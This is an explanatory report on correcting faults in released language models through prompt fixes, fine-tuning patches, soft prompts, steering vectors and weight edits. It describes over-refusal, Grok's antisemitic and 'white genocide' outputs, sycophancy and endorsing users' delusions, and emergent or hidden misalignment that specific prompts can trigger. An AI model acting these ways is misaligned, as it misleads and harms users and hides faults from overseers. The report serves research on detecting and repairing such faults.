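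Anthropic promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It has built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes, and told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. Any change that might make a model less intelligent will get a longer trial, more tests and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will use the public version of Claude Code. These controls make prompt changes safer but slower, so in an emergency a lab may have to add a line to the prompt first and run the longer tests afterwards.

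### Grok's prompt failures

Anthropic's line made a product slightly worse at its job, but xAI's prompt caused serious alignment failures, starting with edits that individual employees could make. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who "thought it would help" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The company reversed the change when users pointed it out.

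#### May 2025

On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, pets and taxes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within hours and many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

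xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say what had happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

#### July 2025

The new measures did not prevent a worse failure two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an xAI software update brought obsolete instructions back into use. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that people could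 still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen.

xAI used ablations, as Anthropic later did, and blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of engagement and to echo hateful posts earlier in the same thread. Matching a user's tone is harmless in most conversations, and the instruction made no exception for extremists.

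The company removed the obsolete code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It apologised and restored the account that Saturday.

#### Doubts about xAI's account

Critics questioned whether the accidental return of old code was the full explanation. Over the July 4 weekend, before the faulty update, xAI had deliberately told Grok in its public prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the revised prompt again encouraged such claims if empirical evidence supported them. The Decoder called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and blamed Musk's efforts to build a political stance into the model. Musk instead said that Grok had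 been too compliant with users, which fits poorly with the offensive posts that nobody had asked for.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the "politically correct" line xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI's account may still be true, because the line may have come from the old code rather than the main prompt file, but its absence means outsiders could not see all the instructions Grok received. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever they changed.

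Other companies' published prompts are incomplete too. Anthropic started publishing prompts for the Claude apps in 2024, but for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Even a complete prompt would not explain everything a model does. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using fine-tuning or other controls that the public could not see.

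### Hiding a fault or buying time

The main criticism of prompt fixes is that they only hide a fault. The tendency remains in the weights, and the behaviour can return when a user argues with the instruction, a conversation runs long or a customer uses the API. A prompt fix can also reduce the pressure to find the cause, because users complain less once the symptom becomes rare.

An instruction in the system prompt can be worth adding even if it would make a poor permanent fix, because it only has to reduce harm until a better one is ready. If it prevents four out of five failures, for example, it is useful during the days it takes to replace the model's weights.

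This defence is strongest for faults that are annoying but harmless, because an occasional failure matters little. It is weaker for agents that delete files, since one failure may do irreversible damage. Flattery is also difficult because users who want praise keep asking for it, so an instruction against flattery has to hold up against their requests and throughout long conversations.

xAI used this kind of temporary fix for Grok 4 in July 2025. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) records that xAI added lines to the system prompt telling Grok to form its own views and not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI later strengthened the wording about identity. According to The Decoder, the company also intended to change the model itself so that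 it would stop consulting Musk's posts.

Ablation, which here means removing a corrective line from the system prompt in testing, can help a lab find out whether the line is still needed. If the old fault returns, the weights still need correcting, even if the product behaves well with the line in place. If the fault doesn't return in a newer model, the lab can delete the line, as Anthropic did with its clarification about the Trump presidency.

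## Fine-tuning a released model to correct one fault

A lab can change a faulty tendency, rather than just hide it with a prompt, by training the released model a little further on examples of better behaviour. The correction also reaches API customers if they use the new version.

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training meant for one task can alter others. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The company had intended the snapshot to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

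### How a patch run works

Suppose a model praises bad business plans. The lab first collects conversations that show the fault, from user reports, audits of live traffic and prompts that its staff write to trigger it. It also writes a guide for graders on what counts as a good or bad answer, because they will otherwise judge the same answer differently.

The lab then needs a better answer to each prompt, which an expert or another model can write. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, took good answers from a safer model and paired each with the faulty model's own answer. They trained a small add-on and left the model's weights unchanged, but the same data would suit ordinary fine-tuning. They dropped pairs whose answers were about equally risky, since the model would learn little from them. They also dropped pairs in which even the better answer was unsafe,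 since these would teach the model to prefer a harmful answer to a more harmful one.

A model fine-tuned only on examples of criticising business plans might start criticising good ones, or get worse at unrelated work. To prevent this, the lab mixes in ordinary requests that the old model handled well, along with similar cases that call for a different response, such as sound plans that deserve praise.

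During training, the lab saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few steps. It compares these checkpoints with the old model, both on the fault and on a wide range of other tasks, and chooses the best one, which isn't always the last. It then releases that checkpoint, often to a small share of users at first.

### The loss functions

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program lowers this loss for each prompt x and its better answer y:

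Supervised loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model in training, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt x and the earlier answer tokens. Σₜ sums the terms over all the answer's tokens. The penalty is the same as in pre-training, except that it applies only to the answer.

Supervised examples show the model what to write but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead:

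DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The better answer is y⁺, the worse one is y⁻, and π₀ is the old model, which stays fixed. Each fraction compares how likely the new and old models are to give an answer. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The smaller the constant β is, the further the new model can move from the old one before the loss levels off. Arif and colleagues set β to 0.1.

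A lab can also penalise drift directly, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

The sum runs over every possible answer y, so labs estimate it from samples. The sum is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Labs multiply it by a constant, λ, and add the result to the main loss.

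Suppose the model can give only two answers to a bad business plan, an honest one and a flattering one, and the old model is honest 20% of the time. The table shows the losses for that model and for two possible patched ones, using natural logarithms, β = 0.1 and λ = 1.

| Probability of the honest answer | 0.2 (old model) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
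| KL divergence from the old model | 0 | 0.33 | 1.36 |
| Supervised loss + KL penalty | 1.61 | 0.85 | 1.47 |

Without the penalty, training keeps raising the probability of the honest answer towards 1. When the penalty is included, the total loss is lowest at a probability of exactly 0.6, so the model still flatters 40% of the time. The penalty limits the intended correction as well as unwanted changes. A lab can reduce the penalty's weight, λ, or apply the penalty only to ordinary prompts, where the model's behaviour doesn't need to change.

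Labs can combine supervised training with DPO. In experiments by Arif and colleagues, supervised training alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. Supervised training followed by DPO produced fluent, safer answers.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It wanted the model to respond better to people with signs of psychosis or mania, people thinking about suicide or self-harm, and people who had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

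OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped update the model. Some wrote ideal answers, and others analysed or rated the model's answers. OpenAI wrote detailed guides defining good and bad answers, checked its definitions and policies with outside experts, and used the guides to train the model and track its performance. In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The updated model replies by acknowledging the user's fear, stating plainly that no aircraft can do this, offering a calming exercise and suggesting that the user talk to a professional, friend or relative.

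OpenAI reported these results:

| Area | Fall in undesired answers in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Compliance in automated tests, August to October | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

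The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing of these results but also the most modest, especially since the comparison was with GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half the answers were bad. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* describes a study in which experts disagreed mostly because they had different clinical training and used different frameworks. A model trained on experts' answers therefore partly reflects which experts the lab chose.

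The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and even an unchanged model tends to score better on a second attempt at such cases. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations, about two-thirds of them with GPT-4o, that were selected for harmful chatbot behaviour. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, 86.2% of the time. When unpatched GPT-4o responded to the same conversations again, the rate was 50.3%.

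The patch may not account for all of the fall in bad responses in live traffic. OpenAI changed its router at the same time, sending sensitive conversations to the patched GPT-5 Instant when users had picked another non-reasoning model. Some people got better answers because they reached a different model.

#### Long conversations

ChatGPT's safeguards had tended to weaken in long conversations. OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations from real situations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. In 2026, Moore and colleagues found that putting 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation with a suicidal user still raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's published example tested how the model handled requests for self-harm instructions, and a model can withhold instructions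 without actively discouraging the user.

In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

#### What lasted and what outsiders could check

Part of the gain disappeared within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the patched GPT-5 Instant scored 0.944 on the mental health test, while its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883. On emotional reliance, the score fell from 0.986 to 0.945. Early measurements in live traffic suggested that performance had improved slightly on mental health and declined on emotional reliance, but both results were uncertain. Even after the patch, the related model GPT-5 Thinking scored only 0.466 on mental health.

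Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests because the company hasn't published them. Willison complained that it disclosed "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond category names. Scores for the same model also changed between reports. The August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October's report and 0.688 in November's. OpenAI had warned that the tests might evolve.

Researchers can run their own tests. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT on August 28 and 29, 2025, five weeks before the October 3 patch, using 79 prompts with psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had written them. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that on the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high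 for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones. GPT-5 Auto, the paid default, gave less appropriate answers to psychotic prompts at nine times the rate for ordinary ones. Repeating the study after the patch would have given an independent before-and-after comparison.

Many outside researchers test through the API, where they may miss parts of the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which used simulated users to compare the API with ChatGPT, notes that OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations did not appear to be active in the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT (1.98 against 1.66), but GPT-5 was almost the same in both (0.77 and 0.78). API tests may therefore be a fair guide to GPT-5's sycophancy in ChatGPT, though nobody tested whether the differences were statistically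 significant.

Later models also do better on tests from outside OpenAI. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 came out five months after the patch and had much other training, so the result can't show how much the patch contributed.

### Forgetting

Training on new examples can erase skills a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The October update may have caused a little forgetting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI may have made other changes in the seven weeks between the two versions, so the patch is only one possible cause.

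In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought the model to the same level on the new task, it lost much more of its old ability under supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence from the old model, measured only on prompts from the new task, consistently predicted this loss, while weight-based measures, such as how much the weights had changed, did not. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a simpler image experiment. A lab can therefore get an early warning of forgetting without testing every skill the model has.

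Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to give, so it doesn't have to change much. Supervised training worked just as well when its examples came from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. They attributed the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty often used in reinforcement learning.

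Expert-written answers may set a higher standard, but their unfamiliar style can pull the model further from its old behaviour. Labs can change the model less by having it write several answers and training it on the ones that experts or graders judge to be good.

### Over-refusal and its opposite

Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. A model trained not to explain how to kill a person, for example, may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. A related mistake is to treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because few users are in crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a patched model gave an unnecessary crisis response to just 1% of the other users, the people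 who received one would outnumber those who showed such signs by almost seven to one.

Safety scores can hide excessive refusals. The main measure in OpenAI's report on the October update was whether an answer avoided disallowed content, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The report gave no separate rate for refusals of harmless requests. A model can also avoid bad answers without giving good ones. Of the models Moore and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the cases that called for it.

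Fixing over-refusal can weaken the refusals the lab wants to keep. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data could unintentionally make it more likely to help with harmful requests. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Rim and colleagues later found that harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

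*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. The researchers added words to harmless requests so that a model would likely refuse them, but kept the original helpful answers. After training on these examples, the model also complied with harmful requests, whereas training on the unaltered requests preserved its refusals. The altered examples taught the model to change from refusing to answering, and it also applied that change to requests it should have refused.

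A lab that wants to reduce over-refusal should therefore include harmful requests with proper refusals in the same training run, then test the model on both harmful and harmless requests. Removing harmful material from the data isn't enough, since the data in this experiment contained none.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing security flaws that the answers did not mention. As a side effect, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely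 disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

A lab may accidentally include bad answers in a patch's training data. If it uses a model to write the replacement answers and a grader misses subtle errors, it will train the released model on confident bad advice.

The effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each on flawed code. To exclude the ordinary damage from fine-tuning, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Training on other subjects can misalign smaller models. Nadaf studied the effect in versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

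#### Causes

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of speaker it should be. If it is trained on code that a careless or malicious speaker would write, it takes on that character everywhere. Nadaf looked for such a character in a model that had not been trained on harmful examples. He gave the model the same answers to read after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics.

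Nadaf then blocked this pattern of activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the model already had the character and training brought it out, though it comes from a single model.

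In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. Measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the choice of judge and threshold, and the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

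#### Prevention

The simplest precaution is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI doesn't give customers the checkpoints needed for this with GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the size of each training step to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

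Nadaf's method prevented misalignment completely in his tests, but it also stopped the model from learning what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A lab would need a gentler version that still lets the model learn the correction. Better pre-training doesn't seem to prevent the misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pre-training data described AI differently. Some behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

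### Does a patch remove a fault or only suppress it?

A patched model that passes its tests may still have the fault and show it only in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

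This experiment supports both sides. Some of the old tendency survived and the standard test missed it, but most of it was gone, and 0.41% is small. Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start hid much more misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. In another test, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

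Another method, inoculation prompting, also left hidden faults. During training, the lab adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is malicious, and then removes the instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not with its normal character. Tan and colleagues used this method to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, and Anthropic has used it when training its own models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless instructions could bring the behaviour back. One especially effective instruction used the "politically correct" wording that xAI blamed for Grok's failure in July 2025. The same wording had no such effect on the original model. Training on the model's own answers reduced these hidden faults but did not eliminate them.

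A repair can also leave part of the fault detectable on ordinary tests. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that one round of harmless fine-tuning lowered a misalignment score from 70.71 to 40.79. Nadaf tried three direct edits to the weights after harmful training, but none removed the harmful tendency.

The best evidence that fine-tuning can remove a fault rather than hide it is that training often affects more than its examples. This spread causes emergent misalignment, but it can also help a lab. After OpenAI's October update, the model's scores also improved on most other kinds of disallowed content, including harassment and personal data, and on resistance to prompts designed to get round its refusals, though OpenAI may have trained on those as well. Schreiber and Goldstein used hostile prompts to test two models whose training had been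 stopped early for hidden misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted the prompts about as well as the copy trained on secure code, which suggests that it had little hidden misalignment. Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully misaligned version, so stopping early had only appeared to work for that model.

In all these experiments, researchers had put the faults in with a few thousand examples. A fault from a lab's main post-training may result from many more examples, in many more contexts, and could be harder to remove. But the lab can look at the data that caused the fault. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try Python strings and fishing trips because they had chosen the bad data. A lab that knows where a fault came from can write similar tests for its patch, while outsiders who see only the finished model have to guess what to test.

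## Removable patches and direct edits to a model's internals

Ordinary fine-tuning spreads a correction across billions of weights, so a lab that wants to undo it usually has to restore the whole earlier model. Researchers have developed smaller corrections that a lab can switch off separately, and ways to change only a few chosen weights. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from small open models.

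### What each technique changes

A model converts each token of its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings pass through 32 layers, which use matrices of weights to compute new lists of numbers called activations.

A soft prompt is a short series of embeddings that the software places in front of the user's text. It works like a system prompt, except that the embeddings don't have to match real words. Developers set the embeddings' values through training, and a person can't read the result.

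A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a small correction to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B, a tall, narrow matrix, and A, a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and B has 16 columns, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

A steering vector, v, is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to a layer's activations, x, while the model is running:

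x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

A weight edit calculates new values for chosen weights and overwrites the old ones.

| Technique | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | The input, before the first layer | Stop adding the embeddings |
| LoRA adapter | Chosen weight matrices, through a separate add-on | Detach or subtract the add-on |
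| Steering vector | Activations, while the model runs | Stop adding the vector |
| Weight edit | The chosen weights themselves | Restore the saved values |

A soft prompt or a steering vector leaves the stored weights alone, so a provider could add one even to a fixed snapshot.

### A soft prompt as a safety patch

Arif and colleagues proposed that AI vendors distribute soft prompts the way software companies distribute patches. In their scenario, a vendor has released a faulty model and has access to a safer one that it can't send to customers, perhaps because it is too large for their devices or belongs to another company. The vendor trains a soft prompt that makes the faulty model imitate the safer one, and sends customers only the soft prompt.

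The patch consists of 50 embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, this is about 205,000 numbers (50 × 4,096), which adds 0.003% to the model's parameter count. The file is 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the whole model.

Training starts from the embeddings of a written instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." It then adjusts only the 50 embeddings, first by supervised training on the safer model's answers and then by DPO. Training one patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor.

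The researchers tested the patches on three faults. For toxicity, they used prompts known to provoke offensive text and counted a prompt as a failure if any of 25 continuations was toxic. For gender bias, they counted sentences containing gendered words such as "he" or "she". For failure to refuse, they sent 320 harmful requests to models that earlier fine-tuning had made too compliant.

| Fault and model | Original | Written safety prompt | Patch | Safer model |
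|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity, Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered sentences, Llama 2 7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered sentences, Vicuna 13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
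| Harmful answers, Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The patch outperformed the written prompt every time, but the prompt was only one generic sentence, and the toxicity tests used models without safety training. A carefully written system prompt on a modern assistant would probably do better.

A LoRA adapter trained on the same toxicity data cut Llama 2's average toxicity score by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch. But it needed about 200 times as many trainable numbers and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. A provider can avoid the slowdown by adding BA to W permanently, but removing the adapter then takes another change to the weights.

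#### Doubts about the results

The size of the reduction in toxicity is uncertain. Patched Llama 2's toxic rate is 12.5% in the main comparison, 18.3% in the test of general ability and 43% in the experiment on combining patches. All three are far below the original model's rate.

The bias patch may have taught the models to avoid gendered words without reducing their underlying bias much. On Vicuna 13B, a measure of the gap between the probabilities of male and female words fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14. Patched Vicuna 7B also gave almost identical descriptions of a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting, calling both "very social and outgoing".

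The refusal results have a similar weakness, because Arif and colleagues did not test whether the patched models still answered harmless requests. The patched models resisted every attempt to trick them into harmful answers, but so would a model that refused everything. For each of the three models, the patched version's answers also had the same perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is for another model to predict) as the safer model's, to four decimal places. This would happen if both gave the same stock refusal to every request.

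Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell after the toxicity patch. Llama 2 fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama 3 from 66.0% to 65.9%, but Aya 23 fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its computer security score dropped from 66% to 52%. The patch had also suppressed toxicity most thoroughly in Aya, which suggests that a stronger correction reduces general knowledge more.

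These models all have 7 to 13 billion weights and date from 2023 or 2024, so they were already old when the study appeared in November 2025. The results show that a tiny patch can greatly change a small model's behaviour, but not that such a patch could correct a subtle fault in a large assistant without making it worse at other things.

### Steering vectors

A lab can make a steering vector without training the model at all. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model answers under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the software records its activations. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

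v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in honest ones. Then v = (2, 0), and steering with α = −1 would change activations of (4, 5) to (2, 5). The lab tries the vector at different layers and chooses the layer where it has the strongest effect. The lab can also use the vector to monitor the model without steering it, by measuring how far the activations point in the vector's direction.

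#### The cost of stronger steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how strongly four models of 7 to 8 billion weights could be steered before they got worse at other tasks. Raj made vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and steered each model in both directions on each behaviour, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, he looked for the steering strength that had the greatest effect while keeping losses on three general tests within a limit, then checked that strength on new questions.

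With the loss limited to one percentage point, 32 cases had no usable setting, and 9 of the remaining 24 passed the second check. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. The strict limit may make steering look worse than it is, because it is hard to show with a small sample that a loss is below one point.

On mathematics, which was not one of the three protected tests, the three-point settings lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points. The decline was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, each of which used just 64 questions. A lab that steers a model therefore has to test each ability it cares about, because good scores on other tests don't guarantee that steering has preserved it.

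Steering also worked less reliably in free conversation than on multiple-choice questions. It lowered sycophancy from 2.29 to 1.35 on a four-point scale, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever direction Raj steered. A lab that tested the hallucination vector only on multiple-choice questions could release a patch that makes hallucination worse.

Written prompts are a strong alternative to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No steering method made a model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects. Side effects generally grew with strength and tended to be worse in languages the researchers had not used to make the vectors. The targets were general concepts rather than alignment failures,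 so prompts might not always work better. Steering could have an advantage in long conversations, where prompts lose influence, because the software can add the vector again at every token. Neither Raj nor Yang and colleagues tested this.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that even the larger Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as uniform steering grew stronger. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only the beginning of an answer kept most of the effect on a 7-billion-weight model and preserved more of its general ability. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then completed the refusal without further steering.

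Steering one trait can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering towards one behaviour could increase a second, while steering towards the second reduced the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. Another method could still forecast many of them, so before applying a vector, a lab might learn which traits to check.

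### Editing weights

Weight editing was developed mainly to correct facts. Suppose a layer receives activations k₀ when the model reads a question about a particular fact, and the editor wants the layer to output z instead of Wk₀. One edit that achieves this is:

W′ = W + (z − Wk₀)uᵀ, where uᵀk₀ = 1

The new output for k₀ is exactly z. For any other activations k, the output changes by (z − Wk₀)(uᵀk), which is zero only if uᵀk = 0. The edit therefore also affects other inputs unless the editor can find a u that has almost no overlap with their activations.

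An edit can also spread too little. A model may give the new answer to the edited question but keep the old assumption when answering related ones. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a failure of ripple effects and reports that larger models handle it better.

Damage accumulates when a lab makes many edits in turn. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), researchers made 1,000 edits in sequence and tested them under realistic conditions. One editing method reached 40.5% reliability, and the others averaged 9.3%. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of general ability to disruption of the most important directions in the weight matrices. Protecting those directions preserved much more of the model's ability, even after 20,000 edits.

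Later training can remove an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that the success rate of edits fell by an average of 38.1% after full fine-tuning and 28.7% after LoRA fine-tuning. The models tested were old, but the risk matters for any vendor whose customers fine-tune their own copies of its models.

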